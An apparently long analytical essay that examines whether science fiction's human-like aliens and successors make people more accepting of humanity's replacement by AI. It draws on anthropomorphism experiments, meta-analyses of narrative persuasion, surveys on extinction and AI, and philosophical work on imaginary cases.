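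The definition stipulates a successor that people would welcome, which a novelist might take several chapters to establish. People have to picture that successor for themselves, and most will presumably picture a kind of wisdom they already admire. They could therefore anthropomorphize it without having read any science fiction.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) opens at another of the symposia, held in September 2025. Not all the speakers favoured replacement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish, and Faggella told him he was brave to have come.

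The influences that come up most readily are from outside fiction. The topics of Faggella's interview with Robert Wright (2026) include how positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, led him to AI research. Sigal Samuel, discussing her Vox article on a podcast with Sean Illing, traced the vision to old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence. Kulveit's list of sources ranges from environmental guilt to Italian Futurism and includes no novel or film. Captain Picard of *Star Trek* appears in the comments below it, but in a slogan against replacement. Alexander also used *Blindsight* as a warning in his essay on successors.

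This is weak evidence that fiction had no influence, because people rarely cite the books they loved at fourteen. If Yudkowsky is right, they also wouldn't notice the assumption they had picked up from those books. The historian Jill Lepore has looked for such influences. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, Hedges says Lepore's book describes, among other things, how science fiction and comic books shaped the early views of the Silicon Valley elite. But people can love science fiction for its rockets and robot servants, so evidence of its influence is far from showing that friendly aliens made anybody content to be replaced.

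People may also meet human-like successors outside fiction. In the discussion of *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter considers a proposal to replace every human with a copy of an existing AI model. He thinks anyone who wanted this now would be crazy, but he can imagine a time when people point to their own AI as "really compassionate, intelligent, poetic". They would be relying on years of conversation, which is better evidence than a novel because the AI can surprise its user in ways no author planned. But it is still evidence about how the AI talks, and a company may have trained it to talk that way.

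The British philosopher Nick Land expects an artificial superintelligence to bring about humanity's extinction, and his acceptance of this does not depend on the successor resembling humans. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who says that Land's school of thought sets out to criticise "our anthropomorphisations of reality". Mind Matters (2026) quotes Lê as saying that Land finds the prospect that nothing human will survive "something joyous", and that all people can contribute is to get out of the way. So a person can reject "humans in funny suits" as firmly as Yudkowsky does and still welcome being replaced. Even Land seems to want something from the successor, though. Lê says that Land is committed to an absolute, if inhuman, knowledge of what is real, a wish that Stapledon's Last Men would have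 recognised.

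## Experiments on human likeness, fiction and human extinction

An experimenter can change one factor and hold the others constant, which a critic comparing novels cannot do. No experiment on people can show how strange real aliens would be, but psychologists have studied how readily people see minds in things, how far stories change attitudes, and how bad people think human extinction would be. Their results are relevant to two parts of the inflation claim: that a human-like mind makes a successor easier to accept, and that what people picture from fiction affects their judgements about the future.

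### Triangles with motives

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a ninety-second animated film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, only one student described the film in strictly geometrical terms. Nearly all saw the triangles fighting, and most thought the big triangle was chasing the circle. Heider and Simmel used a few such words themselves to describe the film in their paper, because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated.

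This is the classic evidence for projection. People who see a bully in a triangle can easily see a child in Lem's ocean. But the famous number is only a count of the people who used some social language, and they may not have used much. Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024), in *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, measured the amount. They rebuilt the film and showed it twice to 53 people, about half of them on a screen and the rest in a virtual reality headset, giving no guidance the first time. In the screen group's first descriptions, about 55% of the statements, such as remarks that the figures were spinning around, had no social content.

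Before the second showing, the researchers encouraged people to imagine that the shapes were acting as humans. The share of statements without social content fell to 26%. The screen group's score for how much social meaning they found in the film rose from 2.2 to 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6. Seeing the film again may explain some of this change, but the results suggest that people project much more when somebody invites them to. A novelist gives readers that sort of invitation by writing that the ferromagnetics will one day have admirable thoughts.

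The headset also increased people's use of emotional terms, which rose from 23% to 40% of their relevant statements the second time, compared with a rise from 28% to 31% in the screen group. The triangles were no more human in the headset, so a more immersive medium may be enough to make people see more emotion in them. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many researchers have kept using the original film. A film with a chase and a door strongly encourages viewers to see a story.

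In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people anthropomorphize more when they know little about a thing and so fall back on what they know about humans, when they need to explain or predict what it will do, and when they are lonely. The first two factors apply to readers of a novel about a successor, who have never met one and want to know what it will do next. Loneliness applies better to the characters. Targ has nobody left when he lies down among the ferromagnetics, and Kelvin is alone on the shore when he forgives the ocean.

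The theory predicts that readers will project most where the author tells them least, which fits the way critics gave motives to Clarke's blank-faced children. It doesn't predict whether this projection will make a successor seem better or worse. Heider and Simmel's students saw a bully as well as a hero, and one critic saw sadism in the children.

### Cleverness and feeling

A successor could be very clever and feel nothing, like Watts's scramblers. Whether readers can picture such a mind depends on how people think about minds. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises the best-known work on this, a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They showed people images and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about mental abilities such as feeling fear. The researchers found two dimensions in the answers. One was agency,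 which covers making plans and carrying them out, and the other was experience, which covers feelings and sensations.

If people judge cleverness and feeling separately, they can believe an author who says an alien is clever but feels nothing. Otherwise, almost any clever alien will seem to have feelings, whatever the author says. Later studies disagree about this. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* found the same two dimensions, with experience accounting for 43% of the variation in ratings and agency for 19%, though morality now went with experience instead of agency. In one experiment, *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* found a third dimension, for morality and understanding emotions, and got two only by forcing the analysis to produce two. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*,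 Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran four studies in which each participant rated a wide range of humans, animals and other things. They concluded that people judge minds along a single dimension, from less mind to more.

If Tzelios and colleagues are right, readers who watch a scrambler outwit the crew will tend to assume that it has feelings as well as intelligence. Watts would then be working against a strong habit and would need all the arguments he gives his characters.

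God is an exception. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* reports that North Americans see God's mind as almost entirely agency. They think he is intelligent and moral but doesn't get hungry or feel pain, pleasure or embarrassment. So some people already revere a mind they imagine as nearly without feeling, which may help explain why readers can accept the Overmind without any sign that it enjoys anything. The comparison isn't exact, because people think of God as moral and Clarke never says this of the Overmind. The paper adds that this picture of God may be much less common elsewhere, so a cosmic mind's appeal to readers could depend on the religion they grew up with.

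Seeing feelings in something also doesn't reliably make people more comfortable with it. Yam (2021) ran three studies on humanoid robots, which many people find unnerving. People who tended to deny others human qualities found the robots less uncanny, as did people who were told to think that way, because both groups attributed fewer feelings to the robots. Hotel guests in Japan who met real robots reacted similarly.

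Koschate, Potter and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Highly humanlike robots brought thoughts of death to mind, and this made them seem uncanny. When such a robot displayed emotions in a social setting, people thought less about death and found it less uncanny. Perhaps a lifelike robot with a blank face resembles a corpse. But both teams studied machines built to look like people, and neither asked whether anyone would want them to take humanity's place. Neither study covers beings that look alien but have warm feelings, like the tentacled Oankali.

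### How far a story moves its readers

The inflation claim also requires that stories change what people think after they finish reading. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments on "transportation", their term for being absorbed in a story. Participants read a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Those who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story suggested, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, and liked the sympathetic characters more. Telling participants that the story was true or invented made little difference. But people who already shared the story's outlook may have become absorbed more easily, so absorption may not have caused all of the agreement.

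Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined the results of many such experiments. Reading or seeing a story had a correlation of 0.19 with holding attitudes in line with it, across 40 studies with 7,132 participants. For beliefs, the correlation was 0.17 across 37 studies. A correlation of 0.19 means that the average person who has read or seen the story ends up closer to its attitude than about 65% of people who haven't, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

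That would be a useful amount of persuasion for a single story, but other reviews find less. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of only 0.063, which corresponds to about 55%. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. This counts against a claim that rests largely on novels, though a patient's story in a leaflet is very different from a novel like *Dawn*. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* found no consistent difference between fictional and nonfictional stories.

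Most of these studies test one story and the opinion it favours. People who love science fiction have read hundreds of stories, which favour different opinions. The loyal Tweel and Heinlein's Bugs may shift a reader's views in opposite directions and leave no overall change.

*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) describes a field experiment on whether science fiction changes how people react to a real non-human thing. Seventy-five people interacted with Telenoid, a humanlike robot, after reading a short story, a factual leaflet or nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), those who had read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others did, and the leaflet didn't have this effect. Mara and Appel had expected a story to help because it gives people a way to make sense of something disconcerting.

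This is the best evidence that fiction can make people more comfortable with something they would otherwise find strange. But the experiment had about 25 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only large effects and needs repeating with more people. The measure was also mild, since someone can find a robot pleasant to meet without wanting robots to supersede humanity.

A follow-up, *Meaning Through Fiction*, compared viewers of a full-length film that had a humanoid robot in a main role with viewers of another film. The robot film gave people a clearer understanding of humanoids, and people with a clearer understanding also associated humanoids more closely with themselves. That association would make a successor seem less foreign. However, the viewers had learned about a robot that a screenwriter invented, so their clearer understanding may just be a more confident one.

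### Extinction without a successor

Testing whether a successor makes human extinction more acceptable requires knowing how people judge extinction alone. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to everybody.

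People who think mainly about the victims will choose the first step, because it involves far more deaths, while those who think mainly about the future will choose the second, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of people but not from losing everyone. The researchers describe people who choose the second step as finding extinction uniquely bad. They gave different groups different versions of the question, and the table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

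| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People whose main cause is preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Humanity has a utopian future if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

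The last column is based on only 65 answers, from people the researchers recruited through groups concerned with existential risk. Most of the answers came from the British and American public. Only about one in five of those given the standard wording found extinction uniquely bad. A reminder of the future roughly doubled that share in both countries. Many people therefore seem to care about the future but don't think of it unprompted.

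In the sterilisation version, nobody dies but nobody has children, which is closest to the situation of Butler's resisters or the parents in *Childhood's End*. In Britain, twice as many people found this ending uniquely bad. The American increase was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Perhaps people notice the lost future more when no one is dying. If so, a gentle supersession could make readers more aware of what humanity is losing. The calm endings in these novels seem to do the opposite, but the novels also put something in humanity's place.

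The utopian version had the largest effect. It told participants that a surviving humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness, and they accepted this and changed their answers a great deal. But it also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the standard version didn't mention, so some of the difference may come from that statement.

None of the versions includes a successor, which might preserve human knowledge and culture or have a utopian future of its own. People might mind extinction less if there were one, but that guess could easily be wrong, because they may want a good future to be a human one. In a separate American sample of 183, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future thought extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. This shows that they value a good human future, but not what they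 would accept instead.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 579 people directly whether human extinction within a century would be good, bad or neither. Across two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, between 7% and 9% said good, and between 21% and 27% said neither. So about three people in ten don't call human extinction bad, even when no successor is mentioned. An experiment on whether people accept being superseded by aliens has to allow for this, or it will mistake existing indifference for an effect of the aliens.

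People agreed most strongly that extinction would be bad because it would destroy all human progress, break our duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to those who died. A successor that kept human science and art might partly answer the first objection, and a painless ending would remove the third. A successor answers the second only if it counts as a future generation of ours. Stapledon encourages readers to see his successors that way by calling eighteen species "Men", and Clarke does so by making the successors human children.

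Most of Coleman's participants imagined extinction as a catastrophe with much suffering, so their answers are only a rough guide to how people judge the quiet endings in fiction. However, they tended to consider extinction bad even without suffering.

### Wording, safeguards and polls about AI

The closest thing to a direct test of human-like description is a study about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues asked Americans for their views on AI, gave them seven or eight pages of articles to read, and asked again. The articles explained either large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, or the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do",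 while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The final sample had 815 people.

The human-like wording made almost no difference. The 13 measures covered topics such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it and whether it will replace human workers. With both kinds of system combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI will match human teachers.

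A fifth group read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell sharply, and the data fitted a change in that opinion about 147,000 times better than no change. They also lost some confidence in safety testing. So people can change their minds in one sitting, and a text's content seems to matter more than whether it uses human-like verbs.

This is a problem for the inflation claim, but a limited one. The alarming articles didn't clearly change how much people worried about losing control, and they probably didn't change views on replacing workers at all. Those are the two questions closest to supersession. If a frightening article can't change people's answers in one sitting, it isn't surprising that changing a few verbs didn't either. The edits were also tiny compared with what a novelist does, since neither version described a system that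 loves its children or weeps at the stars.

Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation between a human and a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who had read the alarming articles used more human-like language afterwards, although the Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, was only 2.7. If the result holds up, fear can make people anthropomorphize, an effect that would apply more to Heinlein's Bugs than to the Oankali.

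Other people's conduct can matter more than the nature of the AI. In a survey experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. They then rated the project from −2 to 2, with positive numbers meaning support. The public averaged 0.04 when told nothing about safeguards, 0.25 when told there were safeguards and −0.70 when told there were none. The last two averages differ by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a survey experiment. The AI was conscious in all three versions. The study wasn't about replacing humanity, but its results fit the pattern in Butler and Yudkowsky, where readers object less to what the aliens are than to how they act.

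Polls measure attitudes to AI-run futures more directly. In *Building an unpopular world* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo reports a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 American adults. The survey covered futures that AI companies present as success, in which humanity survives, but 67% of respondents viewed an AI-run future negatively and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. In addition, 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Teslo suspects that such visions sound wonderful as science fiction, but that people sense how much control they would lose once they picture living in them.

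An earlier poll supports the same conclusion. In the summer of 2025, Verasight surveyed 1,509 American adults for *People worry AI could dominate humans* and found that 69% were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, while 25% were not concerned at all.

Most Americans aren't ready to hand the future to AI, but the polls can't show whether fiction has influenced their views. Stories about friendly aliens might have reduced opposition, and films about murderous machines may have increased it. To separate these possibilities, a pollster would at least have to ask people what they were picturing when they answered.

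### An experiment that would test the claim

No published study appears to test the whole inflation claim. The robot studies measure eeriness, and the extinction studies don't include successors to humanity. Hou and colleagues vary human likeness, but they use explanatory articles that don't tell a story or describe humanity being replaced.

A better test would start with a short story in which humanity dies out slowly, without violence, and another species takes its place. In one version, the successors grieve, tease each other and spoil their young. In the other, they have attachments and pleasures that readers have no words for, like the "antling" in Yudkowsky's essay. Each version would end either with a narrator who welcomes the change or with a neutral report of it. Researchers would randomly assign each reader to one of the four stories.

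All four would state that the successors are conscious, find their lives well worth living and flourish for a billion years, and that nobody forced the change on anyone. Without these facts, readers of the stranger version might reasonably suspect that the successors were miserable, and their reluctance would be sensible caution instead of a failure of imagination. A fifth group would read only these facts. Comparing this group with the others would show whether familiar minds raise acceptance or strange ones lower it.

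Readers would then answer separate questions about whether the successors' future is good, whether it makes up for the loss of humanity, and whether it would be permissible to bring it about. They would also say what they think the successors feel, which would show how much they had added to the story. A week later, the researchers would ask about non-human futures in general without mentioning the story. To support the inflation claim, the effect would have to appear in these answers too.

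In the most informative step, after the first set of answers, the researchers would explain what they had changed, show each reader the other versions, and ask for new ratings of both kinds of successor. Suppose readers had first given the familiar successors 5 out of 7 and the strange ones 3.5. If they now give both a 4, they are treating the earlier difference as a mistake. If they still rate the familiar successors higher, they may think that human traits are valuable in themselves, and the researchers would need a further argument to call that inflation. The new ratings would also show whether readers still accept the influence of the narrator's approval, which is harder to defend because that approval adds no facts about the successors.

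Some people who learn that a story may have swayed them would change their answers just to look fair. To check for this, another group would hear that the researchers had varied something trivial, such as the successors' colour, and then answer again. The researchers would also need several different stories, because with only one they might mistake a fact about that story for a fact about human-like minds.

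If human likeness had as much effect as the average story in Braddock and Dillard's analysis, the experiment would need about 210 readers, divided between familiar and strange successors, for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect were as small as the average in health communication, it would need about 2,000. The larger number is safer, because two versions of one story differ less from each other than a story does from no story. Testing whether the narrator's approval strengthens the effect of human likeness would take about four times as many readers, for a difference of the same size.

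## Can an invented case show what is valuable?

An experiment like that could show whether human-like aliens sway readers, but not whether the readers judge correctly. People who calmly reconsider and still prefer the familiar successors may be right, or they may share a prejudice. Learning about value from Stapledon or Butler requires treating readers' judgments about invented cases as evidence, and there is a well-known argument against using stories that way.

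### Stories as forecasts

Yudkowsky made the argument in 2007, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. More than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned the Terminator films or something similar. He wanted to explain why this was a mistake even though nobody believed the films. A forecaster spreads belief over many possibilities, but an author has to pick one. He illustrates what a story would look like if the author didn't pick by sending a hero into an alien spacecraft with a weapon that has a 30% probability of being a titanium sword, a 20% probability of being an iron crowbar, and a 45% probability of being a black disc from Stonehenge.

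The need to entertain further limits which scenarios writers choose. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out and nothing replaces it. That may be much more likely than an invasion that heroes repel, but it would be no fun to watch. So people who have read a lot of supersession stories may overestimate the chance that something would replace humanity if it died out.

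Yudkowsky once caught himself making the mistake. Someone had suggested that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, and cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and wasn't very impressive. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was defending a fictional character whom Vinge could have written either way.

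These are all problems with prediction. A reader who thinks the Fifth Men should have left Venus alone is applying their own standards to a described situation, not predicting anything. People do the same when they discuss whether they would lie in court for a friend, and it doesn't matter whether the friend ever asks them to.

One of Yudkowsky's complaints does apply to questions of value. He says that when people reason from a fiction they remember, such as a film, they debate the alternatives it presents and forget to look for others. A reader of his own *Three Worlds Collide* can choose between its two endings without wondering why the Super Happies couldn't have changed only volunteers. Authors also choose which cases readers judge, so an author who wants to promote a principle can choose cases that favor it.

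### What a stipulation supports

Suppose a novelist writes that humanity's successors are conscious and wise, and a reader judges that their future would be good. To welcome a real successor on the strength of this, the reader needs a longer argument:

1. A conscious and wise successor would have a good future.
2. This successor would be conscious and wise.
3. So this successor would have a good future.

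The reader's verdict supports only the first line. The second is a factual claim, which the novelist made true in the story by writing it down, so the reader has to find evidence for it outside the story. The more a story stipulates, the harder this gets. If it gives the successor five important features, and each independently has an 80% chance of being true of a real successor, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The reader might reach the same verdict without one or two of these features, but can't be sure which ones after judging only the complete set.

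A real successor to humanity might have every feature of the one in the story and still have others that change the verdict. *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* asks whether two cases that are alike in everything that mattered to the first verdict must get the same verdict, whatever else is different. Someone who approves of wise successors in a story where humanity has already died out may feel differently about equally wise ones who arrive while humanity is still alive. The paper argues that it is hopeless to extract a principle from an imaginary case and apply it to a real one. That seems too strong, because parents do it whenever they ask a child, "How would you like it if she took yours?" But the child's two cases differ very little, while a real supersession would differ from a fictional one in many ways.

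*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) is more hopeful about the method. It compares the weaknesses of imaginary cases to two ways social science experiments can go wrong. An experiment lacks internal validity if something other than the factor under study produced the result, and external validity if the result doesn't hold outside the laboratory. Stories can fail in both ways. A reader may attribute a verdict to the successor's wisdom when it came from the narrator's tone, or may reach a verdict that holds only in the novel. The paper doesn't treat these problems as decisive against the method. *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011) likewise judges a thought experiment mainly by the argument around it, and less by whether the imagined events are possible.

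Invented cases work best against universal claims, such as the claim that any future with more happiness and less pain is a better one. The Super Happies' plan offers both by stipulation, so a reader who still prefers humanity as it is has found a counterexample, at least by their own standards. One counterexample is enough to cast doubt on a universal claim, and it doesn't have to be real. But fiction can't show that a real successor to humanity would be wise, however many novels depict one.

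### Verdicts that readers refuse

Authors can stipulate almost any fact in a story, but they have much less control over moral verdicts. In a very short story by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. A driver named Craig blames them for the traffic jam and shoots them. The story ends by stating that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere else. Readers accept the quarrel, the traffic and the gun on the author's word, but not the claim that Craig did the right thing. This is called imaginative resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* describes a "doubling of the narrator", in which readers start to treat a statement as the narrator's opinion instead of as true in the story. Many readers probably respond this way when Stapledon's settlers call the killing of the Venerians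 "terrible, but right".

Weatherson thinks readers can't accept such verdicts because whether an act is right depends on more basic facts. Once the author has settled who did what and why, the author can't also decide whether it was right. If Weatherson is correct, a narrator who welcomes humanity's replacement adds nothing to the case for it, since only the facts of the story could make the change acceptable.

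Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, argued that readers are mainly unwilling to accept such verdicts. She invented a story in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven. She thinks readers can imagine this by attending to different parts of the story at different times, so impossibility alone can't explain why they resist. In her view, they resist when they feel that the author wants them to apply the story's way of looking at the world to real life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a realistic novel about doctors. Readers bring their knowledge of the real world to it and learn medical facts from it, but they would not want to adopt Craig's morality.

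If Gendler is right, a reader's refusal to imagine a case is good evidence of what the reader already values but poor evidence about the case. For example, refusing to imagine a future shared with the Oankali doesn't show that anything is wrong with that future.

She limited this account to realistic fiction, and readers of science fiction may resist less. Liao and Gendler, in *The Problem of Imaginative Resistance*, report that readers may accept a claim in one genre that they would resist in another, and that early experiments found that genre affects ordinary readers' resistance. Some philosophers go further and deny that there is a special puzzle, because resistance usually disappears once a story supplies enough context. Kathleen Stock, for instance, discusses the claim that a woman named Giselda did right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Stock says readers can make sense of this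 if they imagine that every girl in Giselda's town grows up in unspeakable slavery. A novel can supply a lot of this context, and Clarke spends most of *Childhood's End* doing so.

An author can also use a description to get readers to accept a value judgment without noticing it. To call a successor "wise" is partly to say that it cares about the right things, though the word can seem as purely factual as "six-legged". Readers who would reject "it was right that humanity ended" may accept "a wiser race followed", which commits them to much of the same judgment. It is safer to look at what the successor does and then decide whether it is wise.

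### When a case is too strange to judge

Elster (2011), in *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, considers two arguments against testing moral principles on cases that involve ray guns or non-existent creatures. The first is that principles exist to guide action in this world, so other worlds are irrelevant. He thinks this argument has an important flaw. The second, which he finds more plausible, is that people can't apply their moral competence to a case they have failed to imagine properly. That competence isn't limited to this world, so they could judge a strange case if they managed to imagine it properly.

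What people can picture is different from what is possible. *Experiment THIS!* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who distinguished deeply impossible cases, which break the laws of nature, from merely technically impossible ones. Talking mice may be deeply impossible, but a child can tell whether the mice in a fable treat one another fairly. A single mind made from a million brains might break no law of nature, but nobody knows how to picture what it would be like.

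A case can also be too strange to help with one question but clear enough to help with another. *Experiment THIS!* observes that *Star Trek* is much less useful for thinking about economics than about morality, because an economy with no money and machines that can make almost anything is so hard to make sense of. In *Childhood's End*, readers have to imagine being part of the Overmind to judge whether its future is good, and Clarke gives them almost nothing to work with. They can judge whether it was permissible to take Jennifer by imagining only a baby in a cot and two parents whom nobody asked. If Elster is right, they should trust their judgement about Jennifer much more than their judgement about the Overmind.

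More detail can make an invented case more useful. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, says that people can draw moral conclusions from a story about aliens only if it is detailed enough for them to understand the aliens' choices. He quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley, who complained that her colleagues tend to say they can imagine a tribe "without going to the trouble of actually doing it". Novelists have to do it, because a story fails if readers can't imagine its world. Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, similarly distinguish rich fictional cases, such as *Middlemarch*, from short and wholly invented ones. In *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015), the philosophers Johan De Smedt and Helen De Cruz defend science fiction and fantasy on these grounds, arguing that long, moving stories with seemingly irrelevant details let readers appraise the consequences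 of an idea better than a thought experiment can.

But details that help readers imagine a case can also push them towards a verdict, as the socks and letters in *Star Maker* do.

Kracher also requires that the aliens could exist in our universe, or very nearly. He retells a parable by the architect Adolf Loos, in which a professor shows a saddler a highly original saddle. The saddler replies that he would be just as imaginative if he knew as little about horses. Kracher applies this requirement to the Martians in C. S. Lewis's *Out of the Silent Planet*, who never have more young than they can feed and feel no urge to repeat a pleasure. He argues that such creatures couldn't have evolved, because natural selection requires more offspring than survive. He concludes that Lewis's view that evil entered the world from outside is untenable.

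This requirement resembles the argument that Elster rejects, but it is compatible with Elster's view. Imagining impossible Martians can't show whether such contentment could ever arise, because that is a question of biology, but readers can still ask whether it would be good to live like that.

Even a believable alien is not impartial, because, as Kracher observes, invented aliens have the features of their author's philosophy. The aliens in Carl Sagan's *Contact* are perfectly rational and kind, while David Brin's are confused and quarrelsome and have to learn to get along. Readers who take a moral from either author's aliens are mostly learning what that author already believed.

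### A childless world and kind rulers

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death. He begins with a case in which a person will live a normal lifespan but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He expects most people would be deeply dismayed and lose interest in many of their projects. Cancer research, for example, might seem pointless if its results would come too late to help anyone. Scheffler also uses a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which all of humanity has become infertile. Nobody dies early as a result, but there have been no births for about twenty-five years.

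Concern for children and friends who would die in the collision could explain this dismay, but it can't explain dismay in James's case, where everyone alive will have a full life. If people would still become listless, as they do in the novel, they must have been relying on strangers who aren't yet born. Everyone already knows that they and everyone they love will die, yet most people carry on quite cheerfully. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

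This is a good use of stipulation, because the infertile world rules out an explanation that the asteroid case left open. But the argument depends partly on a prediction about how people would feel, and James's gloomy characters are no evidence for it, so readers have to consult their own reactions. In replies published in the same book, Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf doubted that people would lose as much as Scheffler supposed. Frankfurt thought things like music and friendship would keep their value, and Wolf thought people would still have reason to comfort and care for one another.

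Nobody comes after humanity in either of Scheffler's cases, so they don't show whether a nonhuman successor would be enough. Suppose astronomers in the infertile world learn that friendly aliens will arrive a century after the last human dies, move into the cities and read the books. A mathematician could then hope for readers, but a surgeon working on a better operation for human hearts would gain nothing. Anyone reading this report can ask which of their own work and pastimes the aliens could carry on. If most of these would regain their point, perhaps that person needs someone to come after them, but not necessarily people. In the title of her reply to Scheffler, Seana Shiffrin raised the related question of whether we want to preserve the things we value or valuing itself.

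Bernard Williams gave his aliens much less space in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006, after his death. One kind is benevolent but revolting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and wants to live very closely with us. The other is fairly good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and runs peaceful societies much more successfully than we do. These aliens have found that too much self-assertion by a species or a culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid people of their prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams asks whether anyone ought to side with them on principle and not just because they would win.

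The second kind causes no pain and has pleasant enough faces, so cruelty and disgust can't explain why readers object. They object mainly to the aliens deciding how much of human culture has to go. Readers can check this by changing the details. If the aliens offered the treatment and let people refuse it, much of the objection would probably disappear. If they imposed it but removed only racial hatred, many readers would hesitate, because they would welcome the result but dislike the method.

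Williams also leaves the "peculiarities" vague, so readers end up judging examples they made up themselves. Someone who imagines losing football hooliganism will react differently from someone who imagines losing Yiddish. Midgley's complaint applies here. The reaction to the revolting aliens depends on how long the disgust lasts. Williams asks readers to suppose that it never fades, whereas Butler's Lilith can soon walk beside an Oankali. Only experience could show which is more realistic.

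### Attraction and revulsion as clues

In the essay where he gives his odds, Soares observes that people are captivated by science fiction about meeting and understanding alien minds. He treats this excitement as an important but fallible sign of which outcomes people would favour after reflection. He also thinks that meeting aliens would make the future better, even though humans would then control less of the universe.

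One narrator's tone can't easily explain why so many readers are attracted to so many different stories about aliens. But murders captivate readers too, and the popularity of detective novels isn't a sign that people want more murders. Soares could reply that few readers of detective novels want to live near a murderer, while plenty of science fiction readers would love to meet an alien. Still, these readers are attracted to contact, which requires both humans and aliens to exist, and Soares expects much of the value of alien civilisations to come from their dealings with ours. The attraction therefore supports coexisting with aliens, but not being replaced by them.

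Revulsion is no more reliable than acceptance as a guide to what is valuable. A LessWrong user called KH describes a problem that came up in a discussion. Videos from a future in which alien AIs have replaced everyone would make little sense to us and would probably seem meaningless. But videos from a future in which humans have spent a million years growing into "galaxy-beings" might look just as meaningless, so viewers who recoil from the first future don't yet have a reason to prefer the second.

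In *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, KH still prefers the second future, where some human projects, such as research, teaching and friendship, would carry on in forms a viewer could recognise fairly easily. KH's main answer is that nobody can discover their true preferences by glancing at a video. To judge the galaxy-beings fairly, viewers might have to go through the decisions behind that world in order, hear the arguments, become clever enough to follow them and perhaps try some of the experiences. This could take a million years. KH expects that a human future, if it goes well, would then turn out to be full of projects whose worth we can't yet see, and that an alien one would be full of "incomprehensible valueless nonsense".

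Even a million years of study might not settle the matter. KH compares the viewer to a child who could become a mathematician or a composer and, in either case, would then think the other life much worse.

KH makes less allowance for the alien future, though aliens also make decisions for reasons that a patient student might come to appreciate. KH argues that our own culture and standards will probably get things right more often than the alternatives, but aliens could say the same about theirs. In KH's defense, people have to judge by some standards and have only their own. That is a good reason to care whether human beings shape the future, but it doesn't make a first impression of an alien world any more reliable.

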